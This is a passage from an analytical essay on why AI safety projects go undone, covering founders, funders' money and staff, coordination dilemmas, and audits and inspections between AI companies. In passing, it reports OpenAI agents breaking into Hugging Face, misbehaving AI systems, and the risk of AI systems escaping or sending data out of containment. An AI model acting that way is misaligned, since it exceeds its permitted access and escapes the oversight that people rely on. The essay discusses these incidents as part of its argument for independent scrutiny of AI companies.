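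### What the incubators have produced

Several incubators have tried to increase the number of founders. One of them, Catalyze Impact, published a post describing the plans of the eleven organisations from its London pilot and seeking funding for them. The organisations range from a company building tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware to a group that protects people who report wrongdoing at AI companies. Their funding requests ranged from $50,000 to $2 million. Catalyze Impact said its donor network had already helped some of them get initial funding, but did not say how many or how much.

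It is unclear how much difference the programme made. The hardware company, TamperSec, had been working full-time since September 2024, before the winter programme. It also had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other programmes, so all four supporters could count it as a success. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, but Catalyze Impact reported nothing about those applicants.

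There is even less evidence about other incubators. Kidd says Halcyon Futures, a combined non-profit and venture capital fund, helped launch at least seven organisations, including Goodfire and Transluce. His list doesn't show how much Halcyon contributed to each, or which of its projects failed. He also recommends Seldon Lab, an accelerator, without listing anything it has produced. BlueDot Impact has run its Incubator Week at least three times, and one early graduate is now building an AI safety company. BlueDot's staff also say at least four start-ups have come out of its separate course on AGI strategy. All these counts come from the organisations themselves or their supporters.

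Manifund and Mox planned Surplus, a three-month incubator for software start-ups in San Francisco, for the summer of 2026. According to *Find funding fast*, it was a good time to start a company because safety charities would soon have a lot of money and could spend some of it on commercial services. Supporters of safety companies also argue that sales quickly show whether anyone wants the product, which non-profits struggle to find out. That would supply some of the missing feedback. But customers can want things that do nothing for safety, and the training environments that worried Kidd's critic would probably sell very well.

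### Is the missing founder a cause or a symptom?

When a funder can't find anyone to lead a project, suitable people may be scarce, or they may have considered the idea and preferred to do something else. It's hard to tell which from a list of undone projects. If Kidd's count is roughly right, people have founded about 150 safety organisations, so a general shortage of founders can't fully explain why they chose those projects over others.

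Many of the gaps that Coefficient Giving listed call for institutions, software or diplomacy. This fits Kidd's argument that the field steers people into research. It fits equally well with the explanation that people reasonably avoid these projects because they depend on the cooperation of AI companies and governments, which makes them harder to carry out.

A third possibility is that the idea is good but the people best suited to carry it out have more valuable work to do. Buhl, a commenter on lukeprog's post who had done some incubator work, wrote that founding one project oneself is usually more effective than getting others to found a couple. Buhl's reasons were that it is hard to convey a vision to someone else and to find anyone talented enough who isn't already doing something equally valuable.

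Suppose a senior security engineer would have a 25% chance of making the router software succeed. Success would produce $60 million of benefit and the attempt would cost $3 million, so the attempt would be worth $12 million on average after costs. If the engineer's present job does $14 million of good over the same period, they should stay in it. A junior engineer with only a 10% chance of success would produce $3 million on average after costs, and should make the attempt if their present job does $1 million of good over that period. A funder who approaches only the most impressive candidates might be turned down by all of them and wrongly conclude that the idea was bad or that nobody suitable existed.

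Coefficient Giving's experience recruiting founders is the best evidence that the shortage is real. Lukeprog wrote that its staff can find more founders by spending more time searching, and that much of their success has come from people outside their immediate networks who went on to build large organisations. As in the matchmaking pilot of 2021, these founders' earlier inaction was probably weak evidence about the quality of the ideas. But Lukeprog did not report in the post how many candidates had turned the funder down or how many of the new organisations had disappointed it. The funder also reshapes projects around the people it recruits, so a success may be evidence that it found a good founder but not that the original idea was sound.

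Tailwind should help to distinguish between these explanations, because its pay and funding terms remove some of the usual reasons for declining. If well-qualified people accept its funding and start some of the listed initiatives but repeatedly pass over others, a shortage of founders will be a much less convincing explanation for why those others go undone.

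## Funding and the capacity to assess projects

A founder who is ready to start may still fail to get funding, for any of four reasons that people tend to describe as a lack of money. Funders may have too little money in total. They may have judged that the project falls below their funding bar. They may have money but no time to decide how to allocate it. Or the donor behind the money may refuse to fund that kind of work.

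The applicant often gets the same short email in each case. The cases differ in which other applications the funder rejected and in what happened to its money.

| Why the project has no money | Rejected applications | The funder's money | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little in total | include many the assessors liked | runs out | more money |
| Below the funding bar | mostly scored low after a proper look | may be left over, saved for better projects | a better plan or founder |
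| Nobody to assess it | include many that nobody read closely | sits in an account | more assessors or faster decisions |
| Donor restrictions | include good ones, all of certain kinds | goes to other kinds of work | a different donor |

A low score after a proper look is evidence against the idea. The other three situations reveal almost nothing about it.

The funding bar also depends on how much money is available. Suppose the router software needs $3 million and would return $12 per dollar, and a fund with $10 million spends all of it on projects that return more. If the fund has $13 million the following year and gets similar applications, it can pay for the software too, even though the software is no better. An old rejection may therefore reflect the fund's budget that year more than the quality of the project.

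### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023 good projects went unfunded because there wasn't enough money. Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that year, received about 600 requests totalling around $150 million. One evaluator found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard they had used in earlier rounds, and guessed that they would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. They expected the round to pay out only $5 million to $10 million. Rethink Priorities was trying to launch new organisations in the same year, so the high bar it faced was partly due to the shortage of money at the time.

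The main funders now have far more. Manifund estimates their giving to AI safety as follows:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
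| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million |

Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its grants in this area by 1 November. But funding is clearly growing. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

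### Money waiting for somebody to assign it

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams and posts as lukeprog, argued that the main shortage was now grantmakers. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He said that if he hired one fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer people than it had planned to, and had just extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

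Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. A former colleague also reported regularly seeing proposals that plausibly met the standard for funding get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time for them. The colleague guessed, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating AI safety grants.

Better evidence comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, which roughly tripled its staff in about a year while its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If the new staff had been funding projects the team would previously have rejected as too weak, the good done per dollar should have fallen. But the team was judging its own grants, and most were too recent to have produced much.

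Muehlhauser added that active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. This can leave promising projects undone. Suppose a grantmaker can renew a $5 million grant in 40 hours, and the renewal does $3 of good per dollar. Recruiting a founder for a new $500,000 project takes 200 hours, and the project does $12 of good per dollar. The new project does four times as much good per dollar, but each hour spent on the renewal produces $375,000 of good, against $30,000 for the new project. A funder with plenty of money and few staff should therefore do the renewal first.

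Most entries on a list of undone ideas are new and have no leader, so they end up at the back of this queue even when they are excellent. Muehlhauser's team nevertheless closed a public call for proposals to free up time for active grantmaking, which helps projects the staff have already thought of but puts others at a disadvantage.

### Five organisations that could use $10 million

In a reply to Muehlhauser, Scott Alexander found it hard to believe that money had to go unspent. He named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes on temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works and is easy, and that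 if it is too hard to do well, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser would not discuss particular groups, but he gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving thinks well of might still have a gap in its budget:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from anyone else is harder to get.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear the bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient Giving can't recheck every grantee every few months.
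- It is in the queue for a renewal or expansion, and nobody will have time for it soon.

He thought Alexander might also have missed some large grants that Coefficient Giving had just approved. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five organisations, most of them within the past year.

Overdue rechecks and long queues result from a shortage of grantmakers. Hiring more of them would not help an organisation that falls below the funding bar, and one that wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving needs other donors. So even by Muehlhauser's account, a lack of grantmakers explains only some of the gaps.

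Muehlhauser wondered whether people with more time and context would have made all the same grants as SFF. He also expected his new staff to work mostly on strategy and on finding founders, whereas nearly all of SFF's grants respond to applications. I think that distinction resolves Alexander's dilemma. A month of part-time work may be plenty for judging an organisation with a staff and a record but far too little for judging a project that doesn't exist yet. But Alexander made a good case that Coefficient Giving could get money to established groups faster.

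One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which of the four reasons applied to each of its applicants. This would take little effort, and it would stop people from assuming that Coefficient Giving had judged a project to be weak when the project was only waiting in a long queue.

Alexander has faced the same limits in his own grants programme, which is not restricted to AI. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) he reported funding 42 of 654 applications. He wrote that many of the others had great ideas but went unfunded because he could not evaluate them in enough depth, had a conflict of interest or lacked the money, or because they did not suit the programme's approach to grantmaking.

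### Has hiring helped?

By September Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations and required fewer approvals, so that only one person besides the investigator had to actively agree to a typical grant. It was "hiring aggressively" but still described staff time as its main constraint. Five weeks later, Manifund reported that Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles and counted 43 people on its AI teams. It may have filled the posts or had nobody to manage more recruits. Muehlhauser had said in May that he could hire people straight from university, but only as many as his experienced staff could supervise.

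Funders are giving out money faster, but much of it is in very large grants. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Those three grants total about $300 million. Making large grants makes sense for a funder with plenty of money and too few staff, but it does little for an applicant who needs $50,000 and whom the funder doesn't know.

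Smaller funders have taken over some of that work. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November, almost all of it in 2026. It decides on its smallest grants in five days on average and also offers $20,000 to $200,000 to start a new project. The shortage has therefore probably eased for tiny grants and very large ones, but it is less clear whether it has eased for projects that need a few hundred thousand dollars and a careful assessment.

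### When $1 million ran out

*We're building grantmaking.ai*, an April 2026 announcement of a public database of funding opportunities, gave the same diagnosis as Muehlhauser, that billions of dollars were coming and the field lacked the grantmakers, speed and infrastructure to use them well, especially on small projects. To test the platform, its founders offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. While applications were open, someone answering questions on the launch post wrote that there seemed to be plenty of money but few great applicants.

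According to Manifund, the round drew 581 applications. The organisers screened out 143, and reviewers endorsed 91. The million dollars paid for 33 projects. If all 33 were among those endorsed, another 58 endorsed projects went unfunded in the round. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding them would have cost roughly $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give this year.

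In this round, the assessors had done their work, but there was too little money to fund every project they endorsed. One reviewer's endorsement may be a lower standard than a larger funder would apply, so such a funder might have rejected some of the 58. Still, a field with more than $1 billion a year can evidently be short of money for small grants.

Promising AI safety projects go undone partly because of the cost of assessing them. If an assessment takes two days and an assessor's time costs $800 a day, the assessment costs more than 5% of a $30,000 grant but about 0.05% of a $3 million grant.

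Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a funding round in which money did not run out. A call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers drew 474 applications. The funder had planned to spend about $5 million but awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations because it received so many good applications. Other Coefficient Giving funds expected to support up to 16 more.

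Funding rounds in these different situations had similar acceptance rates, so the rates alone don't show which problem a round had. The careers call's main fund accepted 5.9% of applicants, grantmaking.ai 5.7%, and Alexander 6.4%. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for alignment research and announced 60 grantees, an acceptance rate of at most 7.5%.

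### The fund that closed

For years, an unknown person with an early idea could ask the Long-Term Future Fund for money. The fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and August 2026. Its managers closed it that month, when it still had about $3.7 million and a pool of pending applications.

In *Closing the LTFF*, a departing manager explained that many of the grants the fund's managers found most exciting also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. These included grants to individuals, to businesses, and for work close to policy. Others threatened the charity's reputation. Such grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and what the charity could handle had begun to influence which grants the manager would consider. The manager thought the charity's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted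 to work within it.

A project refused for this reason could be cheap, well planned and good enough to fund. The refusal may also go unrecorded, because an assessor who knows the lawyers will object stops considering that kind of proposal.

The same manager doubted that a shortage of evaluation hours was the biggest obstacle to spending billions well. They thought the field more urgently needed people who notice important things that others have missed, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop that ability. The fund therefore relied mostly on people who assessed grants part-time alongside other work. This arrangement suited the fund's purpose but left it fragile, because the managers all had other things they could do. The fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, and 20 in 2025.

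Its successor has a full-time head and about $1 million. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the field lacks organisations, but also asks for donations because the fund could use several times as much money. These claims are compatible because a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens, and many large funders don't make grants that small. If nobody pays for pilots, there will be fewer organisations for the large funders to support later.

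Small donors to AI safety projects have lost some of their usual sources of guidance. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, reports in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can will not rely on its evaluation of the old Long-Term Future Fund to judge the new one, because the team and scope have changed.

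### What one donor will not fund

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. As a private foundation, Good Ventures cannot pay for political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. It also has its own preferences. In January 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours listed several kinds of work it had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether digital minds could be sentient.

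Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. If restrictions made no difference, Good Ventures would already have funded the better projects, and there should be no such gap. Coefficient Giving wants to attract outside donors, so its numbers warrant some caution. But I find it hard to explain a gap that large without restrictions of some kind.

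Todd also estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. When one donor is that large, its refusal can end a project that other funders would have liked, and several rejections may be based on one judgement. If Coefficient Giving refuses a project because of a legal restriction and smaller funders take this as a bad sign, they may refuse it too, starting an information cascade.

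A new founder may be unable to apply to the largest funders. According to Manifund's summary, none of the five largest takes general applications, although Coefficient Giving runs Project Tailwind and calls for proposals on particular subjects. The largest funder that does take general applications is SFF, which expects to give $64 million.

### Money from the companies under scrutiny

More donors would reduce the dependence on Good Ventures, but many of the new ones will probably have made their money from AI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the philanthropic assets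 of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Paying out 10% of that a year would yield $37 billion, close to Berger's figure, and the money would be spread across all causes, not just AI safety.

If the companies' valuations halved, so would that sum. TNW argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then shrink just as the case for it grew stronger. It cited Redwood Research, which depends on philanthropy and helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The worry about money is sound, since the collapse of FTX showed how quickly a fortune can disappear. It is less obvious that scrutiny matters more when valuations fall, because a company short of money might cut its safety staff but might also build less powerful systems.

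Donors may also avoid work that threatens the source of their wealth. Someone who holds a large stake in Anthropic could sincerely believe that technical research is more useful than campaigning for strict limits on AI companies, and outsiders couldn't tell how much the shares had influenced that belief. Some funders try to limit the problem. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. By default, Coefficient Giving donates its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it doesn't profit from the policies it supports.

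### Paying for results, or trusting more people

One entrant in an essay competition on managing the coming increase in funding argued that hiring more grantmakers was right but not enough, because case-by-case review takes more labour as funding grows. The entrant proposed prizes of $100 million or more, smaller bounties for specific results, and promises to help pay for safety tools that meet a published standard. Funders would describe the result they wanted, and anyone could try to produce it.

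The essay's model was the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-passenger craft into space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million in total trying to win. The essay counted this as leverage, but in a field short of founders it would also be a serious drawback, because 25 teams would have spent years pursuing a prize that another team won. Founders without savings couldn't enter unless someone else paid their salaries while they competed.

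A prize also needs a test that is hard to cheat. The router software might have one, since a funder could hire attackers to try to steal a dummy model and award the prize to the first product that stopped them. It's hard to imagine a similar test for treaty advocacy or for training future officials. SFF's new prize for inspections between AI companies should give some idea of how widely prizes can be used.

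Funders can also let more people decide. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records $5.1 million in 331 grants by 22 people, each with a budget to spend on their own judgement. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for fast grants, about $20 million in total, up from $4 million when it began. This approach draws on people who would never take a full-time grantmaking job, though it doesn't reduce the labour needed. A project that one of them dislikes can still go to another. This also makes the unilateralist's curse worse, so the approach best suits cheap and reversible projects.

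Software may take over some of the reading of proposals. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a project to test whether AI could make first-round shortlisting more consistent, thorough and efficient. The organisation's generalist reviewers have limited time for each proposal and often work outside their own expertise. If software could do this well, small grants would be much cheaper to assess. But software that learned from generalist reviewers' decisions would probably reproduce their mistakes, including rejecting odd proposals that a specialist would have recognised as good.

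## Coordination among those who could act

A good project can go undone even when capable founders are available and funders have money to spend and time to assess proposals. Each person who could do it may be leaving it to the others, or may wrongly believe that somebody is already doing it. Some projects also need the agreement of companies that no founder controls.

### Leaving it to somebody else

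In a volunteer's dilemma, one person's effort would benefit everyone, and each person hopes someone else will make it. *Let George Do It*, an economics paper on the problem, gives the example of a hazard that goes unreported because everyone believes someone else will call. It credits the sociologist Andreas Diekmann with a simple model, published in 1985.

In the model, N people each decide, without talking to one another, whether to act. If at least one of them acts, everybody gets a benefit b. Anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person would therefore act if they knew that nobody else would, but not if they knew that somebody else would.

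If the people are interchangeable, there is one equilibrium in which they all behave alike. Each acts with a probability that makes acting and waiting equally attractive. Let q be the probability that any one person waits. Acting is worth b − c for certain. Waiting is worth b unless all the others wait too, which happens with probability q^(N − 1). The two options are equal when q^(N − 1) = c ÷ b, so the chance that all N people wait is:

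P(nobody acts) = (c ÷ b)^(N ÷ (N − 1))

When the cost is half the benefit, this gives:

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 21% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% | 15% |

In the model, adding people who could do the job makes it less likely that anyone will. The economist Mancur Olson claimed in 1965 that larger groups do worse at supplying things that benefit all their members, and the model gives one reason why they might. In the model, two people also sometimes act when one would have been enough.

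People who care about everyone's good can still face the dilemma, because acting may mean giving up the good they would have done in their present jobs. If a founder weighs only a lost salary of $300,000 against $60 million of good from the router software, the loss is 0.5% of the benefit, and the chance that nobody acts is below 0.5% for a group of any size. But if a project would do $20 million of good, and each of ten engineers would have to abandon work worth $10 million, the ratio of loss to benefit is again one half.

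When people wait for one another, inaction by a large group is also weaker evidence against an idea than inaction by a small group. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being good, everyone can tell good ideas from bad, nobody takes up a bad one, and good ones go undone as often as in the table. Inaction by two people then lowers the probability that the idea is good to 20%, but inaction by ten lowers it only to 32%. In the earlier example, which also started at 50%, ten people decided independently and their inaction lowered the probability to 12%.

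Experiments have not supported the model's gloomiest prediction, that larger groups are more likely to end up without a volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, tested groups of different sizes in a laboratory. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but the larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often. In another experiment, with groups of 3 to about 100, people volunteered more often than the model predicts in most conditions. It is hard to know how far these results apply to founders, who give up years rather than a little money. But they suggest that individuals hold back when others could act, and that in a big enough group somebody usually acts anyway.

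Founders can also reconsider next year, which the model doesn't include. If ten people faced the same choice afresh every year, a good project would go undone for five years in a row only about 2% of the time. The true figure would be higher, since people who expect another chance have more reason to wait. Even so, waiting better explains a delay of a year or two than a decade of neglect.

The obvious remedy is to ask one person by name to take on the project and tell the others who could do it. That person then knows that nobody else will do it, and the others can continue their own work. Active grantmakers do some of this. Asking one person can backfire if they take months to decide and then decline, because the others will have assumed in the meantime that the project was taken.

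### Claims that outlive the work

Announcing a project prevents duplication if the team finishes the work. Teams that give up rarely say so, and the original announcement often stays online and discourages people who might have taken over the project.

Funders provide some well-documented cases, because Manifund regularly compares what they promised with what they did. The Navigation Fund announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but it seems never to have given that money, and the claim is no longer on its website. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023. The fund named no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down.

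A fund can also look inactive while it is still giving. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has announced no grants on its website since its launch in 2023, but it put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. A founder who relied on websites would have expected money from the Navigation Fund and ruled out the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

An expiry date on claims would help. Suppose any team that announces the router software has a 30% chance of delivering it, and newcomers wait three years before they conclude that a silent team has given up. Three teams trying in turn would take nine years and have about a 66% chance of at least one success. If claims lapsed after a year without visible progress, the same three attempts would take three years, with the same chance of success.

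Nobody owns an idea, so only custom could enforce such a rule. Funders could strengthen the custom by announcing that they won't reject a proposal as a duplicate if the earlier team has reported nothing for twelve months. The right period would vary, since a team working on treaty verification might have little to report after a year. A team that had lost interest could also keep its claim by submitting an empty progress note if nobody read it.

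### Work that outsiders cannot see

Some projects that appear undone are already under way, but public records don't show them. Coefficient Giving's public grants database omits its very large grants to Resolution and Redwood Research. Over two weeks, the Long-Term Future Fund's database gained seven back-dated grants, raising its recorded total for 2026 from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. Anyone who used these databases to measure neglectedness would have overestimated it.

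Those gaps come from slow or incomplete record-keeping, but AI companies also often have reasons to keep safety work secret. A company that already runs something like the router software would have good reason not to publish a description, because people trying to steal its model could use it. An outsider would then find no product, paper or organisation, and would add the idea to a list of undone projects.

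A prospective founder who asks a company's employees which tools already exist may not get an answer. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who have read about them will probably be more careful about answering a founder's questions.

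Because of secrecy, even a diligent search can mistake a crowded area for a neglected one, as happened in 2023. If only a few companies would use a piece of software, a founder may have to ask them formally about their existing work, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, before writing any code.

### The first to try pays for everybody

*Economic Development as Self-Discovery* (2003), by the economists Ricardo Hausmann and Dani Rodrik, explains why too few people test new ideas. It is about poor countries, where nobody knows in advance which goods local firms could produce cheaply enough to export. An entrepreneur who tries one and fails bears the whole loss, but if the attempt succeeds, others copy it and compete away much of the profit. Patents usually don't prevent this, because the discovery is that a familiar product can be made profitably in a new place. Hausmann and Rodrik concluded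 that governments should encourage first attempts and then withdraw support from those that don't work.

An AI safety founder has no profits to lose and may welcome imitators. But if the project fails, the founder loses time and perhaps reputation, while the lesson would mostly benefit other people. The founder may never write it down, because doing so takes work and advertises the failure to future funders.

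Suppose a team spends $100,000 on the router software and then discovers that no AI company's security staff will let a start-up's product inspect their traffic. The team closes without saying why. If three more teams make the same attempt, a two-page note from the first team could have saved them $300,000. A fifth founder would still find an attractive idea that nobody appears to have tried.

A funder could pay for the first test of an idea and hold back the last tenth of the grant until the team publishes what it learned. That would give founders a reason to report, but it wouldn't guarantee candour. A founder who hopes to work with AI companies later may hesitate to name the one that refused to cooperate, even though the next team needs that information.

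### Registers, and policies without advocates

A public register could record who has claimed each project, what progress they have made and which attempts have failed. The most useful entries would give the people committed to the project, the date of their last reported progress and the reason any earlier attempt stopped. An entry listing ten people as "interested" might do harm, since each of them could reasonably leave the work to the others.

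Keeping a register accurate takes a lot of work. Manifund's bulletin covers only funders, who are far fewer than projects, yet it often needs corrections for dead links, revised totals and removed job postings. Companies would still keep their secret work out of a register, and listing a dangerous idea would risk the unilateralist's curse, in which one person acts on an idea that most others think is too harmful to pursue.

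Even when people know about a gap, no one is obliged to fill it. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, has argued that some AI policies are orphans because no organisation has taken responsibility for promoting them. A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, agreed that the movement was highly uncoordinated, with everyone pushing their own idea. The member suggested that a coalition should unite behind precise limits on unacceptable risks, which CeSIA was already working on.

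It may well be a good choice, but every group could make the same offer in good faith and the orphaned policies would still have no advocate. One person who had tried to coordinate American advocates said the effort had helped somewhat. But organisations have different funders, principles and interests, and telling them about one another's work does not make them settle on a single task. A funder who wants an orphaned policy to have an advocate will probably have to pay for one.

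### When others have to agree

Outside audits of AI companies show how a project can have people, money and a detailed plan and still be stuck. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that independent auditors check the companies' safety and security practices, with deep access to their private information. Miles Brundage had just founded an institute, AVERI, to promote such audits. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Apollo Research, which could do some of the auditing, had existed since 2023. But Brundage said that nobody was forcing companies to work with outside experts.

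After a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, Anthropic and OpenAI changed their minds and said they would do more with outside evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that six companies, including these two, signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September that mentions an independent external auditor or evaluator. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The idea was no better than it had been in January, and most of the people were the same. At least for audits this deep, the obstacle had been getting the companies' consent.

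Getting consent can also be the most expensive part of a small project. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a protected computing environment. The protection added less than 5% to the computing cost, and the main expense was the legal agreements and code review. Even then, the collaborators published their method without the model's score. A 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and UK AISI had used GPT-2, an old and weak model, in place of a current one. A project list that priced only software and computers would badly understate the cost of work like this.

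A company may refuse a proposal because it dislikes it, or because it doesn't want to go first. Sharing incident reports, for example, is less attractive if competitors stay silent and newspapers write only about the company that disclosed. Conditional pledges can help companies in this position. Each could promise to adopt a common reporting standard if at least three of its four main competitors did, so none would risk adopting it alone.

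Funders already do this with money. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor and one of the largest donors to AI safety, offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons if others gave $10 million. Since 2025, SFF has also made some grants as matching pledges, which pay out in proportion to what a recipient raises elsewhere.

Access to a company is much harder to measure than money. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. OpenAI's agreements give assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. One assessor, Apollo, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.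 The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. If Anthropic's commitment had depended on OpenAI's, the two companies could now be arguing about whether OpenAI had met the condition.

Pledges therefore need exact terms and someone to check that they are kept. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call on governments to speed up the development of technology that would let parties who distrust one another verify an agreement. Such technology would make conditional pledges more credible, but it would not persuade a company that expects to gain from having no standard.

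### A prize for inspecting a competitor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's new prize offers $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, which is work that requires the companies' consent. The inspections would address dangers that arise before a model's release, such as leaks from a laboratory or an AI system sending data out of the closed environment meant to contain it. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million and will add up to $5 million more, at a rate of one dollar for every two from other funders. The prize therefore reaches $20 million only if others contribute $10 million.

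杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, a Chinese news report, lists three parties that every inspection needs:

- an independent, non-governmental supervisor with expertise in auditing AI, which starts the inspection and takes the main responsibility for it
- a competing AI company, which works as the supervisor's contractor and contributes specialists, computing power and AI systems
- the company under inspection, which has to agree to it

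The companies have some reason to cooperate, because an AI system that escapes or is stolen from one laboratory endangers the others as well as the public. But they are also bitter rivals. Ough (2026) observed in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that their chief executives rarely support one another in public. A company might reasonably fear that an inspector on loan from a competitor would learn how its next model works.

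A founder could build the supervising organisation but could not make two competitors take part. Suppose each company would agree with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. A founder who needed two particular companies would have a 9% chance of getting both, while a founder who could approach five and needed any two would have a 47% chance. The 30% is invented, and refusals probably cluster because companies watch one another. Still, a founder should avoid designing an inspection around a single pair of companies.

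Nobody had publicly come forward by 1 November, as far as Manifund's bulletin shows. That isn't much evidence either way, because the Chinese report on the prize had appeared only three weeks earlier. The prize has no deadline or formal application, so a supervisor could be negotiating with two companies without anyone else knowing. OpenAI's November agreements do not seem to qualify, because they involve outside assessors and no competing AI company.

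A prize works well when the sponsor can't predict the winner, according to *AI safety prizes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Inspections have few credible supervisors, so a funder could pay one of them to try rather than offer a prize. Cheating is also a danger, because it is easy to establish that an inspection took place but much harder to establish that it was thorough. A supervisor that needs a company's permission, and stands to collect at least $5 million if the company agrees, will be tempted to accept a gentle inspection. SFF offers to vet plans in advance and could reject weak ones, but the vetting is optional.

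Because the prize pays only at the end, a supervisor that puts its chance of success at 10% should spend no more than $500,000 pursuing the $5 million. Months of negotiation between lawyers could easily cost more than that. SFF says it will consider grants for prospective inspections, which would reduce this risk.

Even the full $20 million might not interest a large AI company that is worried about its secrets. Brundage thinks insurers and big customers could have more influence by refusing to cover or buy from companies that haven't had an independent audit. A founder who took that route would need to persuade an insurer before approaching the AI companies. The insurer would want assurance that its clients wouldn't move to another insurer with looser requirements.

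## How a prioritisation process can test each explanation

The five explanations for an undone project call for different remedies, and the wrong remedy can waste money or do damage. Better pay for founders won't help a project that is waiting for an AI company's consent. If people have been avoiding an idea because it is dangerous, better pay may cause the harm they wanted to prevent. Development economists face a similar problem because poor countries lack many things at once, and some have a method for finding the shortage that matters most.

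### Brazil and El Salvador

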